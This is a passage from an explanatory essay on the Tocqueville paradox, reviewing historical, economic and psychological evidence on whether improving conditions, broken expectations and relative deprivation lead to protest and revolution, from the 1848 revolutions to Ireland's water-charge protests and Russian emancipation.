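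Food prices had fallen again by early 1848, but Berger and Spoerer argue that the food crisis had turned into an industrial one, because families who had to pay more for bread bought fewer manufactured goods. Prussian textile output fell by 24% in 1848 and French manufacturing output by nearly 11%. The revolutions themselves caused some of this decline by taking workers away from their jobs. After allowing for this, Berger and Spoerer attributed about a third of the Prussian fall and a little under a quarter of the French one to expensive grain.

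Repressive governments were no more likely than others to face a revolution, but the revolutions they faced were more likely to be violent. Governments in Belgium and the Netherlands, which were not repressive, avoided widespread violence by quickly reforming their constitutions.

Prices and revolutions match very closely, but the 27 states provide fewer than 27 independent cases, because eleven were German and news of one uprising encouraged the next. Hunger alone was not enough to cause unrest, since a similar rise in food prices in 1854–55 caused none. Berger and Spoerer suspect that the crisis led to revolutions in 1848 only because liberals, democrats and peasant leaders offered hungry people a political alternative.

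They did not test whether states that had grown quickly before 1845 were more likely to revolt, as Davies would have predicted. But the price shock alone correctly predicts whether a revolt occurred in 25 of the 27 states, which leaves little for earlier growth to explain.

### French disturbances from 1830 to 1960

The crisis of the 1840s was exceptional. The sociologists David Snyder and Charles Tilly examined whether hardship also explained unrest in more ordinary years. In *Hardship and Collective Violence in France, 1830 to 1960* (1972), they tracked political violence and measured hardship by prices and industrial output. If economic disappointment drives violence, disturbances should have been larger or more frequent when prices and output were worse than people had come to expect.

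Snyder and Tilly concluded that the French record fit neither this pattern nor the J-curve, and that government repression explained more of the violence. They saw collective violence as part of a struggle for power between organised groups and the state, in which what the government does matters more than how prosperous people feel.

Snyder and Tilly used past economic figures to infer what the French expected, rather than measuring it directly. A supporter of Davies could object that they inferred wrongly, but this would also undermine Davies's own evidence, because he inferred expectations in much the same way.

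Davies objected that a long series containing every kind of disorder was not a fair test of a theory about revolutions. Miller, Bolce and Halligan (1977), in *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots*, report this objection and find it astonishing, because Davies had applied the J-curve to student protests, draft riots and the Pullman strike of American railway workers.

These results are compatible with the evidence from 1848. A correlation over 131 years mostly reflects small ups and downs, so a rare catastrophe can have a large effect without changing it much. The French figures may also include years like 1854–55, when food was expensive but Napoleon III's government tolerated little opposition. Such years would weaken the correlation between prices and violence, even if other years of expensive food ended in revolution.

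### The American riots of the 1960s

Davies also thought the J-curve explained the riots in Black neighbourhoods of American cities in the 1960s. He divided average family income by average years of schooling, both for non-white Americans and for the whole population. The non-white figure rose from 57.5% of the figure for the whole population in 1940 to about 86% in the early 1950s, then fell to about 74%.

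This is a rise followed by a fall, but Miller and colleagues point out that the fall came about a decade too early. Davies argued that violence against Black people in the South in the 1960s finally turned the earlier frustration into rebellion. His index has a worse problem. People with little schooling earn more per year of schooling than people with a lot, and Black Americans had less schooling on average. When Miller and colleagues recalculated the index from surveys of individuals, Black Americans came out slightly ahead of white Americans in four of the seven years, so the index is not a credible measure of which group was deprived.

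Miller and colleagues then used what people said about their own finances in national election surveys from 1956 to 1968. They focused on the North, where most of the riots took place.

| Black respondents in the North | 1956 | 1958 | 1960 | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances better than a year earlier | 33% | 21% | 46% | 21% | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| Expect finances to improve | 60% | 68% | 54% | 36% | 72% | 37% | 27% |

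The share who felt better off rose and fell repeatedly, whereas the J-curve implies a steady climb until 1964 and then a continued fall. The fall after 1964 was smaller than the two before it and had stopped by 1968.

The theory also assumes that people who are doing well come to expect further gains. If so, the answers to the two questions should have been strongly related until 1964 and less so afterwards. But the correlation was −0.24 in 1958 and 0.71 in 1960, and it became stronger after 1964. Miller and colleagues rejected all four predictions they tested.

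Each survey had only 52 to 184 Black respondents from the North, so chance alone could move a figure by roughly 7 to 12 points in either direction, which is too little to explain swings of 25 points. Miller and colleagues suggest that the swings themselves may have contributed to the riots, because the share of white respondents in the North who felt better off stayed between 34% and 39% in every year except 1964. They present this only as an idea for further research.

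The second row of the table is also a problem for Davies, whose theory needs hopes to keep rising for a while after conditions get worse. The share who expected improvement fell by almost half in two years. People can stop expecting something and still feel entitled to it, but the surveys did not measure entitlement. The loss of hope is closer to what happens in Hirschman's tunnel when people lose patience. The riots, which began in earnest with the Watts riot in Los Angeles in August 1965, might also have caused it. The surveys didn't record who rioted, so they can't show whether the people who had lost hope were the ones who did.

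### Growth and collapse across countries

Knutsen (2014), in *Income Growth and Revolutions*, studied 150 countries between 1919 and 2003 and found that low short-term growth made both attempted and successful revolutions more likely. As Davies had predicted, revolutions were also more common after J-curves, in which a boom is followed by a slump. They were more common too after the simple declines that Gurr called decremental deprivation. But Knutsen attributes most of this to the economic crisis that both patterns share, so a boom before the slump seems to matter little.

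When a slump and a rebellion occur together, the rebellion may have caused the slump. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) tried to address this problem using data from 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. Many of these economies depended on rain-fed farming, so the researchers used changes in rainfall to isolate changes in growth that the fighting could not have caused. They found that a fall in growth of five percentage points raised the likelihood of civil conflict in the following year by half (for example, from 20% to 30%).

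Ciccone's (2011) comment on the paper, also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, disputed this. Miguel and colleagues had measured changes in rainfall from one year to the next. A drop can mean a dry year, or a return to normal after an unusually wet one. Ciccone argued that the result came from those wet years, and that conflict was unrelated to rainfall in the latest data. *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, a reply to an earlier version of his argument, attributes his results to faulty code, outdated conflict data and weak statistical methods. The size of the effect in Africa is therefore less certain than the original estimate suggests.

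Economic decline is also associated with milder forms of unrest. Caren, Gaby and Herrold studied 145 countries between 1960 and 2006 and found more protests and similar events when growth was low (cited in Korotayev, Sawyer and Romanov, *Socio-Economic Development and Protests*, 2021). The effect was strongest during extreme decline and in countries that were not democracies.

The evidence on income levels, as opposed to income growth, is less reassuring. Korotayev and colleagues report that richer countries have more anti-government demonstrations than poorer ones, up to an income of about $20,000 per person. This is largely because richer countries tend to have more educated people, larger cities and fewer harsh dictatorships, all of which make protest easier. When the researchers compared countries that were similar in these respects, higher income went with fewer protests.

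Revolutions follow a similar pattern. In *Wealth and Rebellion*, Ustyuzhanin (2024) found that unarmed revolutions, in which crowds try to bring down a government without an army of their own, were most likely in middle-income countries between 1950 and 2019. His estimates put the peak at very roughly $10,000 per person. He argues that people in very poor countries seeking to change the government are more likely to take up arms. People in middle-income countries have more to lose from a war, but they also have the education and networks to organise mass protest. Rich countries can buy off or absorb most discontent. *Economic development and revolutions* (2026), in Conflict Management and Peace Science, also argues that the relationship between development and revolution is curved.

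Growth itself had no clear effect in Ustyuzhanin's models, which used the average growth rate over five years. The estimated effect was slightly positive in some models, slightly negative in others, and never statistically significant. This doesn't contradict Knutsen, because a five-year average can hide a crisis. A country that grows by 5% a year for four years and then shrinks by 15% has an average of 1%, which looks like slow growth.

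So a sudden fall in income is a better short-term warning of unrest than growth is. Over decades, though, growth may bring a poor country into the income range where mass protest is most common. The paradox might be partly right about that slower process, but protest probably becomes more common because people are better able to organise, which can happen without anyone feeling cheated by prosperity.

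### The Arab uprisings, Chile and Ireland

Three recent cases seem to fit the paradox much better than the averages do.

The Arab uprisings began in Tunisia in December 2010 and reached Egypt within weeks, after years of economic growth in both countries. Elena Ianchovichina, an economist at the World Bank, argued in *Eruptions of Popular Anger* (2018) that the usual statistics did not capture the problem. Poverty had been falling and measured inequality was not especially high, but people had become much less satisfied with their lives, particularly in the middle class. Governments had long offered secure public jobs and subsidies in return for political obedience, but they could no longer afford to. Private firms did not create enough good jobs to make up for this, and the best opportunities often went to people with connections.

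A graduate who can't get the kind of government job his father had may never have lost income, so his grievance fits an expectation gap better than a real loss. But some people had also suffered real losses. Food prices rose sharply in 2010, and corruption and police abuse left people poorer and less safe regardless of the growth rate.

The uprisings also aren't a dozen separate confirmations of the theory, because one could encourage another. Egyptians had just watched Tunisians bring down their president, and in Ustyuzhanin's models, a revolution in one country can roughly double the odds of another in the same region. A frustrated population can also stay quiet if its government has enough money and police. Ustyuzhanin describes how Saudi activists called for a "Day of Rage" on 11 March 2011, but only one man turned up in the capital, and the police arrested him. Some small protests followed,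 and the government paid civil servants an extra two months' salary and announced large investments.

Chile was among the richest countries in Latin America when protests broke out in October 2019, and it had cut poverty sharply since military rule ended in 1990. The immediate cause was a 30-peso rise, about four US cents, in Santiago metro fares. The protests soon spread to pensions, health care and education, and a popular slogan was that the issue was thirty years, not thirty pesos. The OECD's *The structural causes and politics of discontent* (2021) cites Chile as evidence that unrest is not confined to countries with the most obvious difficulties.

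But Chile's economic growth had slowed from about 5% a year in the early 2010s to about 2% a year after 2013. Chileans were still getting richer on average, so this may be the closest of the three cases to an expectation gap without a fall in income. The link between the slowdown and the protests is a plausible inference, because growth figures alone can't show how much people had expected.

Blocked opportunity may matter more than slow growth. The OECD cites Houle, who studied more than 100 countries and found more riots, strikes, demonstrations and revolutions where people had little chance of moving up in society. The OECD also describes riots in 2012 and 2013 in two poor regions of Tanzania, where the government had promised that newly discovered natural gas would transform the local economy. People there accused the government of breaking its promise. Must and Rustad, who studied these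 riots, argue that inequality between regions was not enough to cause them until people began to see it as unfair. The rioters had not grown richer, so their case fits the "revolution of rising expectations" but doesn't support the paradox.

Ireland is the best documented of these cases. The economy shrank by almost 10% in 2009, and unemployment rose from under 5% in 2007 to a peak of 14.7% in 2012. During years of tax rises and spending cuts, Irish people protested less than people in Greece or Spain. But tens of thousands of people repeatedly took to the streets in 2014 and 2015, when Ireland had the fastest-growing economy in the euro area. The trigger was a law that made households pay directly for water for the first time.

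For *The Deprivation-Protest Paradox* (2018), Power interviewed 200 protesters at seven national demonstrations and spent three months with a group of activists in a small city. He had earlier found that many Irish people blamed the crash on their own excessive borrowing and spending during the boom, and accepted austerity as a consequence that everyone had to share. When the recovery came, they expected to share in that too. Protesters knew that the official figures were good, but when Power asked whether there was a recovery, one group answered, "Not for us, not for the ordinary Joe Soap". Protesters blamed politicians and bankers, and thought the rich were taking the gains.

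This resembles the angry phase of Hirschman's tunnel, but many protesters had also suffered real losses and knew of the recovery mainly from the news. One man told Power that he had earned €40 from eight hours of driving a taxi, and others were unemployed or complained of taxes and rents they couldn't afford. Consumer spending, a better guide to families' living standards than national income, was still falling in 2013 and rose by only 1.7% in 2014. People could also resent the water charge without envying anyone, because it was a new bill.

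Power interviewed only people who were already protesting, so he can't tell whether they felt more left behind than neighbours who stayed at home or simply had more practice at organising. The earlier period was not entirely calm either, since a march through Dublin in February 2009 drew around 100,000 people. The anger still had political results. The governing coalition lost its majority in the February 2016 election, and in July 2017 the government announced that it would refund the water charges.

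### Growing countries that stayed calm

A list of revolts that followed growth can make growth look dangerous even when it isn't, because most countries grow in most years. Suppose economies grow in 80% of years, and the chance of a revolution is 1% in a growing year and 2% in a shrinking one. Over 1,000 years of national history, there would be eight revolutions in the 800 growing years and four in the 200 shrinking years. Two thirds of the revolutions would have come during growth, even though the risk was half as high in growing years.

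A finding that the OECD reports has the same problem. Newman studied 79 countries that had food protests or riots between 2005 and 2015 and found that most of the events happened where human development, a measure combining income, health and education, had been improving. A J-curve would produce this pattern if food prices jumped after years of progress. But human development was improving almost everywhere in those years, so it would have been improving in most countries without riots too. Newman also found that unrest was less frequent where human development was higher.

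Unarmed revolutions are rare. Ustyuzhanin counts them by country-year, meaning one country observed for one year. They began in about 1.3% of the country-years he studied by a strict definition (126 cases) and about 2.5% by a looser one (239 cases). Even by the looser definition, a typical country would have one about every 40 years. If rapid growth doubled the risk, a fast-growing country would still have no new unarmed revolution in about 19 years out of 20.

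West Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden grew quickly for a quarter of a century after the Second World War without a revolution, and so did Singapore after independence in 1965. The political scientist Daniel Treisman found that faster growth improves a leader's chances of staying in power in the short run, which fits these cases better than the idea that improving conditions cause unrest. *The impact of income on the taste for revolt* (2004), which analysed surveys of about a quarter of a million people, found that support for revolution fell as incomes rose.

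Countries that were calm in this sense still had protests. In May 1968, after two decades of strong growth, millions of French workers went on strike, and for a few days the government seemed close to collapse. President de Gaulle called an election, and his supporters won it easily. In Japan, huge crowds protested in 1960 against a security treaty with the United States, and the prime minister resigned, but the economy and the governing party continued to thrive. Growth didn't prevent either outburst, but it may have helped both governments survive.

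South Korea is harder to classify. It had one of the world's fastest-growing economies when mass demonstrations in June 1987 forced its military-backed government to accept direct presidential elections. Many of the protesters belonged to a middle class that growth had created, as Ustyuzhanin would expect in a middle-income country. Treisman's work suggests how growth could have helped the dictatorship for years and still prepared the country for democracy. He finds that higher income leads to more democratic government over 10 to 20 years, mostly because countries that have grown richer are more likely to become democratic once the old ruler has gone.

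## Does feeling deprived lead people to protest?

National figures can show that unrest followed a boom or a slump, but not how the people involved felt. Psychologists instead ask individuals whether they are worse off than they should be, then check whether those who say yes are more willing to protest. On average, they are slightly more willing. The link is stronger when people feel that their whole group has lost out, but even then most of them probably don't protest.

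### What 210 studies found

Smith and colleagues found more than 860 studies of relative deprivation written up to January 2010 and kept 210, which covered 293 separate samples and 186,073 people. They required each study to have asked people directly about a comparison that left them worse off. This excluded 99 studies that inferred people's feelings from national statistics, including Gurr's, which used figures for trade, living costs and economic growth.

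| Outcome that researchers compared with relative deprivation | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Internal states, such as stress, low self-esteem and poor health | 0.17 |
| Individual behaviour, such as stealing, drinking or taking a second job | 0.12 |
| Attitudes to other groups and to the political system | 0.12 |
| Collective behaviour, including protest and approval of political violence | 0.15 |

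When the researchers counted each study once and pooled all the outcomes, the average was 0.11.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means two things show no tendency to rise or fall together. Squaring it gives the share of people's differences on one measure that the other can account for. A correlation of 0.11 therefore accounts for about 1% of the differences, and 0.17 for about 3%. The rest comes from other causes, chance and poor measurement.

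Even a small correlation can matter when behaviour is rare. If 500 of a town's 1,000 adults feel deprived, and 41 of the 50 adults who join a march are among them, the correlation between feeling deprived and marching is about 0.15. Deprived people are more than four times as likely to march as everyone else, but 459 of the 500 don't march. The correlation helps predict who will march, but not how many people will.

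### Personal and group grievances

Much of the older research compared personal grievances with political outcomes, ignoring Runciman's distinction between personal and group deprivation. Smith and colleagues therefore separated tests by whether the grievance and the outcome were at the same level. Among the better-quality tests that asked people how they felt about their disadvantage, or whether it was fair, the average correlation was 0.23 when both were personal or both concerned a group, and 0.11 when the levels differed. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes between people. By comparison, a well-known meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.21 between contact with other social groups and lower prejudice towards them.

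In a study of university teachers, those who were angry that their university paid its staff less than comparable universities did were more willing to protest (a correlation of 0.33), while those who were angry about their own pay reported more stress (0.38).

For collective behaviour alone, the correlation was 0.20 when people compared their group with another group and 0.16 when they compared themselves with a member of another group. The difference could easily be chance.

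Relative deprivation also requires anger or resentment, which researchers have seldom measured. In nine projects that asked people directly whether a comparison made them angry or resentful, the average correlation with various outcomes was 0.34. For collective behaviour, however, questions about how people felt correlated no more strongly (0.14) than questions about whether they had noticed a gap (0.15). Anger may well matter for protest, but the evidence comes from only a few studies.

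These studies are also weak evidence that feeling deprived causes protest. Only twelve of them followed people over time, and only three were experiments. Protesting might instead make people feel deprived. For example, a person might join a protest because a friend was going, and be convinced by the speeches that her group had always been treated unfairly. The studies that followed people over time found correlations about as large as the others did, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule this out. Unpublished papers and dissertations also reported correlations about half as large as those in journal articles, although that difference could be due to chance.

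The biggest gap in research on the Tocqueville paradox was that nobody had properly tested Gurr's three patterns of deprivation on individuals. To compare people's lives with their hopes, researchers often asked them to place themselves on a ladder with the best possible life at the top. Someone on the sixth rung may want to reach the tenth without feeling entitled to it, so a low rung does not necessarily indicate deprivation. The evidence linking deprivation to protest is therefore better for people who resent what others have than for people whose own gains fell short of their expectations.

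### Injustice, identity and belief in success

A sense of injustice is only one of the things that distinguish protesters from other people. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action*, combined 182 results on three motives: perceived injustice, efficacy (the belief that people acting together can succeed) and identity (how strongly people see themselves as members of the group). Each had a medium-sized effect, even after allowing for the other two.

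In their model, identity also strengthens the other motives. A nurse who thinks of herself mainly as a nurse is more likely to see a low pay offer as an insult to nurses and to believe that nurses can win. An identity that is already political, such as being an active trade unionist, has a stronger effect than belonging to a group.

A later meta-analysis of about 400 samples added moral conviction as a fourth motive. It also separated studies of what people said they would do or support from studies of what they had done.

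| Motive | Correlation with intentions or support | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Injustice | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Efficacy | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Moral conviction | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Injustice accounts for about 15% of the differences in people's intentions but only about 6% of those in their behaviour. The estimated link between moral conviction and behaviour comes from just ten results, so it may be weaker than it appears.

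About four fifths of the results on injustice concerned intentions or support rather than behaviour. Saying that one would join a strike carries no risk, while a striker loses pay and may lose his job. Even the "behaviour" in these studies was often self-reported participation or a mild act such as signing a petition. Where the measures included violence, the correlations were lower for identity (0.26, against 0.41 for peaceful action) and for injustice (0.29 against 0.37). Few studies covered violence, so this research is a much better guide to petitions and demonstrations than to riots.

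All the motives together accounted for about 27% of the differences in collective action, which is far more than relative deprivation does alone.

Lalot, Marinthe and colleagues (2023), in *Mobilising IDEAS in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tested a similar model on people who opposed their own government. They surveyed 1,536 people in Scotland, Wales and Kent in October 2020, while COVID-19 restrictions were in force. Respondents who thought the government's handling of the pandemic was making people in the UK worse off were more likely to feel that it was discriminating against citizens, and to be angry. People with those feelings, and those who were confident that citizens could achieve something together, were more likely to believe that major change was necessary. People who believed this were more willing to act against the government.

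In this survey, group deprivation mattered but personal deprivation did not. Identifying as a nurse or a miner can set someone against the government, but people who identified strongly with their nation were in some respects less inclined to oppose it, partly because they felt less deprived. This is close to Hirschman's idea that people are more patient when they feel they belong with those who are getting ahead.

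### Differences between countries

Psychological evidence suggests that relative deprivation affects people more in countries that prize individual achievement. Many of these countries are rich, which gives some reason to doubt Olson's expectation that rich countries would cope with growth better than poor ones.

Smith, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Cultural Values Moderate the Impact of Relative Deprivation*, reanalysed the earlier meta-analysis with a few additions, for a total of 303 samples from 31 countries. They scored each country's individualism with an index first based on surveys of IBM employees in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Deprivation predicted people's reactions more strongly in individualistic countries. The average correlation was 0.16 in the United States, 0.24 in Canada and 0.03 in Mexico. The researchers suggest that people in individualistic countries accept fewer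 justifications for unequal treatment and pay more attention to their own position.

This result is less certain than it looks. The United States supplied 126 of the samples, and many other countries only one or two. The pattern was clear only in the 97 samples designed to represent a larger population. The analysis controlled for a country's income inequality but not its wealth, which could partly explain the pattern. It also combined every kind of reaction, from stress to protest.

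The same researchers surveyed 6,112 students in 28 countries and again found stronger effects in individualistic ones, particularly on life satisfaction. They didn't ask about protest. The nearest question was about trust in politicians and political institutions, which was lower among students who thought their country was doing badly, especially in countries where people are less willing to accept that some have much more power than others. People in individualistic countries may therefore be unhappier about being left behind without being any more likely to riot.

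### Organisation and opportunity

Most people who feel cheated have a good reason not to protest. Suppose a successful campaign would be worth £500 to everyone in an industry, whether or not they took part. One more marcher might raise its chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth 5p to that marcher, far less than a day's lost pay. Olson made this argument in general terms in 1965. It led sociologists, who had been asking why people were angry, to ask how anyone overcame this incentive to stay home.

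In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) sought to explain social movements through money, labour, organisations and outside supporters. They were willing to assume, quoting an earlier textbook, that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to support a well-organised movement with powerful backers. They also thought organisers could create grievances.

McCarthy and Zald's example was the American campaign for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. Congress was already considering the bill, and the American Medical Association had said that older people were not complaining about their care. A lobbying group set up by the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, then organised older people to support the bill. Older people did need money for medical treatment, but they did not start the campaign. McCarthy and Zald also pointed to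 white liberals from the North, who gave time and money to the civil rights movement in the South without sharing the grievance behind it.

In *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?*, Charles Tilly (1973) rejected the idea that rapid social change leads to violence by making people discontented. He thought that change affects conflict mainly by altering who is organised and what resources they have. He and his collaborators had found less collective violence in France since 1830 when cities were growing quickly, and his earlier work with Snyder had found no clear link between hardship and violence there.

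His main example was the Sicilian revolution of 1848. In January a manifesto circulated in Palermo, calling for a revolt on the king's birthday. A few small crowds turned out on the day. Bands of farm workers soon joined them from the countryside, and within two days four committees were running a kind of government. By mid-February, committees held power almost everywhere on the island. But their supporters had different aims, as farm workers were seizing land, middle-class liberals wanted a constitution and self-rule, and local strongmen wanted to protect their positions. The coalition was still divided when the royal army returned, and by May 1849 the king was back in control. The Sicilians' grievances help explain why so many joined, but their organisation explains much more about how the revolt spread and why it failed.

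The claim that there is always enough discontent is too strong. If grievances were constant, the European states that had revolutions in 1848 should not have differed so clearly from the others in how sharply grain prices had risen beforehand. McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial. They drew mostly on American left-wing organisations, most of which had the freedom and money to organise openly. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, added resources, organisation and political opportunity to the older explanations based on discontent, although he thought that group organisation mattered most.

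Gurr came to much the same view forty years after *Why Men Rebel*. In *Why Men Rebel Redux* (2011), he accepted Tilly's argument in *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) that organisation is the immediate source of political action, but complained that Tilly had not examined how grievances and beliefs affect the way people organise. He also withdrew his suggestion that people who respond violently to injustice are not rational. He noted that many recent protesters against globalisation were young people in rich countries, who on the whole had benefited from it. Their protests show that people who are better off may still protest, and that people can protest on behalf of others.

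Governments can affect each stage by causing the grievance, banning the organisation or agreeing to the demand. Gurr reports that governments that respond with reform are seldom the targets of rebellion. This is hard to reconcile with Tocqueville's warning that a bad government is in danger when it starts to reform.

### Mutinies in the Royal Navy

Surveys measure feelings well but dangerous action badly, while histories of revolts have the opposite weakness and usually leave out the places where nothing happened. Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood (2015), in *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion*, avoided the weaknesses of both by comparing British warships whose crews mutinied between 1740 and 1820 with a random sample of ships from the same period whose crews did not. Mutiny was punishable by death, so sailors did not join one lightly.

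Nearly every sailor had reason to complain. A ship about 160 feet long could carry 500 men, officers could flog them, and pay rates dated from the middle of the previous century. Yet mutinies were rare, so hardship alone was not enough to cause rebellion. Hechter and colleagues argue that sailors put up with conditions they had expected.

The researchers called these permanent hardships structural grievances. They used the term incidental grievances for harms that sailors had no reason to expect, such as a sudden threat to their safety. Mutiny was most likely when a crew suffered both. A shared shock affects everyone at once, which makes it easier for men without leaders or formal organisation to act together. The captain was also easy to blame, because he controlled nearly everything on board. A sailor with a complaint against his officers had to submit it to those same officers, who usually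 ignored it.

Van Zomeren and colleagues found the same contrast in psychological research. People's sense of injustice and efficacy predicted action better when they faced an incidental disadvantage than a structural one.

Warships are an extreme case, since the crews were small, isolated and unable to leave. The researchers also had to infer grievances from naval records, because nobody had surveyed the men. In this explanation, the sailors expected a bad but predictable life, which events then made worse. The study is good evidence that broken expectations can lead to rebellion, but it provides little evidence about people whose lives are improving more slowly than they had hoped.

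### Inequality between groups and civil war

Researchers who study civil war had a similar argument. In the early 2000s, influential studies by Fearon and Laitin and by Collier and Hoeffler found little connection between civil war and inequality among individuals. They put more weight on conditions that make it easier to fight, such as a weak state or a supply of poor recruits. Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug replied in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (2013) that these studies had measured the wrong kind of inequality.

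Two countries can have the same inequality among families but different inequality between ethnic groups. For example, each might have four families who earn 10, 10, 30 and 30. If both poor families belong to one ethnic group and both rich families to another, one group earns three times as much as the other. If each group has one poor family and one rich one, the groups earn the same. Cederman and his co-authors found that ethnic groups were more likely to rebel if the state shut them out of power or if they were much poorer than the rest of their country.

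This matches the psychological finding that group deprivation is the form of deprivation most closely linked to collective action. But the researchers inferred the rebels' grievances from their group's position, so the result does not show that the rebels felt deprived. Ethnic groups also often have their own territory, leaders and networks before any conflict starts, which equally aggrieved workers in the same occupation may lack.

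### What turns a grievance into action

No study has tested all of the following conditions together. The evidence for the first two and for the belief in success comes mostly from surveys, and for the others mostly from history.

- People think that their disadvantage is unfair, and they resent it.
- They see it as something that has happened to a group they identify with, and not only to them.
- They can blame somebody who could have acted differently, such as a government or an employer.
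- They believe that acting together could work, and that complaining or waiting for an election will not.
- An organisation, outside allies or a sudden shared shock helps them to act at the same time.
- The authorities neither meet their demands nor make protest too dangerous or costly.

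## Why can promised reforms anger the people they are meant to help?

Gurr thought reforming governments seldom face rebellion, while Tocqueville warned that reform can be dangerous. Both could be right if the outcome depends on whether people receive what the government promised them.

### Louis XVI's announcements

Tocqueville argued that the French authorities stirred up the poor by trying to help them. In 1776 Louis XVI tried to abolish the forced labour that maintained the country's roads. In his decree he said that the poorest of his subjects had built almost all of these roads without pay, while the benefit went to landowners, nearly all of them privileged, whose estates rose in value. He also tried to end the guilds' restrictions on who could practise a trade, and called the guilds tyrannical. Within months the crown had restored both forced labour and the guilds, so peasants went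 back to mending the roads after the king himself had called the work unjust. Tocqueville thought it dangerous for a king to say such things, and far more dangerous to say them and then change nothing.

Privileged people talked about the suffering of the poor in public because they assumed that the poor either weren't listening or couldn't understand. In a quarrel over the grain trade in 1772, the high court at Toulouse accused the government of putting the poor at risk of starvation, and the king blamed the court's ambition and the greed of the rich. Both sides printed such documents by the thousand. Assemblies of landowners who paid no taille, and intended to keep it that way, published accounts of the terrible harm the tax did to peasants.

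Early in 1788 several provincial assemblies asked every parish to list its grievances. They wanted to know how many residents enjoyed tax privileges, what these residents' property was worth, and how much they would owe if everyone paid at the same rate. The replies Tocqueville found named each privileged person, estimated his income and counted the bushels of corn the village owed him. He thought the inquiry inflamed the peasants by showing them who had wronged them and how few those people were. He had only some of the replies, though, and the peasants may have been just as angry before the inquiry.

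The inquiry of 1788 drew attention to old abuses, and doing so can anger people even if nobody promises to end them. The decrees of 1776 also included a promise that was then broken.

### A model of broken promises

Finkel and Gehlbach (2018), in *The Tocqueville Paradox*, argue that governments often raise hopes they cannot satisfy because the people who have to carry out a reform are often the ones who lose by it. A government that wants to give land to peasants, for example, may have nobody but the landlords to do the work in the countryside.

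1. The central government promises to transfer a share γ of some resource, such as land, from a local elite to the citizens.
2. The government delivers in full on the part of the land that it controls. The elite controls the rest, a fraction λ of the total, and decides what share of it, x, to hand over. It can choose anything from nothing up to γ.
3. The citizens look at what they have received and decide whether to rebel.

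Citizens judge the result against two reference points. One is the share they had before the reform, γ̂, and any improvement on it eases their grievance. The other is the promise, and any shortfall from it adds to their grievance. Finkel and Gehlbach give the improvement a weight of β and the shortfall a weight of 1 − β. Added up over all the land, this simplifies to

**grievance = λ × (γ − x) − β × (γ − γ̂)**

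The first term is the land that the elite kept but ought to have handed over. The second is the credit that citizens give for the improvement the government promised. Citizens rebel if their grievance is greater than the cost of rebelling. That cost depends partly on luck, so the elite has to guess it when choosing x. In a rebellion the elite would lose a share p of the land it controls, so it has a reason to hand some over voluntarily.

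In a hypothetical district, landlords own all 100 acres. They would lose 45% of the land they control in a rebellion. Peasants give improvement a weight of 0.4, and the cost of rebelling is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. A negative cost means that peasants would find rebellion attractive even without a grievance. The landlords choose whatever leaves them with the most land on average.

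| Acres under landlords' control | Acres promised | Landlords hand over | Government hands over | Peasants receive | Chance of rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 65% |
| 80 | 90 | 16 | 18 | 34 | 75% |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 37.5% |
| 20 | 90 | 0 | 72 | 72 | 27.5% |

When the landlords control most of the land, a bolder promise nearly doubles what the peasants receive, from 18 acres to 34, but it also makes rebellion more likely because it leaves them 56 acres short of the promise instead of 32. Fear of rebellion makes the landlords give up more land, but always by less than the promise grows, because giving up land is a certain loss while rebellion is only a risk. In all four cases the peasants have more land than before, so their anger comes entirely from the gap between what they expected and what they received.

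When the government controls most of the land, the landlords hand over nothing, because their share is too small to make much difference. The peasants still receive most of what the government promised, and a more ambitious promise makes rebellion less likely.

Finkel and Gehlbach prove that a bolder reform raises the risk of rebellion if λ, the fraction of the reform under local control, is greater than β, the weight people give to improvement, and lowers it if λ is smaller. Peasants who gave great weight to any improvement would be less likely to rebel after a bolder reform, even if landlords carried out most of it. Finkel and Gehlbach did not estimate β for any real population, so a government can't use the model to work out in advance how much local control is too much.

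A government can escape this problem by doing more of the work itself or by punishing landlords who hold back. If it could force the landlords in the example to hand over everything, the chance of rebellion would be only 25% after the 50-acre promise and 5% after the 90-acre one. But a government that has to rely on landlords usually can't punish them either. Finkel and Gehlbach write that "weak states are often weak in every respect." A weak government that fears unrest may do best to promise less.

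Landlords would also concede less if they had less to lose from a rebellion, which would make rebellion more likely. If they would lose 35% of their land in a rebellion instead of 45%, they would respond to the 90-acre promise by handing over 12 acres instead of 16, and the chance of rebellion would rise from 75% to 80%.

The results hold in two variants of the model, one in which peasants also rebel to seize land and one in which unrest in one district encourages it in others. The model assumes that citizens believe the promise. People who never believed it would have no reason to feel cheated, so the formula would overstate their anger.

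### The emancipation of the Russian serfs

Until 1861 about half of Russia's peasants were serfs, legally bound to noble estates. One of Tsar Alexander II's main aims in abolishing serfdom was to prevent a revolt. In 1856 he told the nobles of Moscow that it would be better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below, and two years later he publicly announced that he would abolish it.

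The manifesto of February 1861 gave the serfs personal freedom at once but left the terms for land to be settled. Each landlord had a year to draw up a charter setting out how much land the peasants would have and what they would owe for it. Peasants could agree with the landlord to take a quarter of the maximum plot for free. Otherwise they went on paying or working for him until he chose to sell, and then repaid the state's loan for the purchase over 49 years.

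The government had no national land register, and its political police and gendarmes numbered fewer than 5,000 for the whole empire. It appointed "peace arbitrators" to check the charters, but had to choose them from the local nobility. The novelist Leo Tolstoy, who was one of them, wrote that the landlords wanted to beat him up and put him on trial. More than a quarter of the arbitrators had quit by 1863. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of that year.

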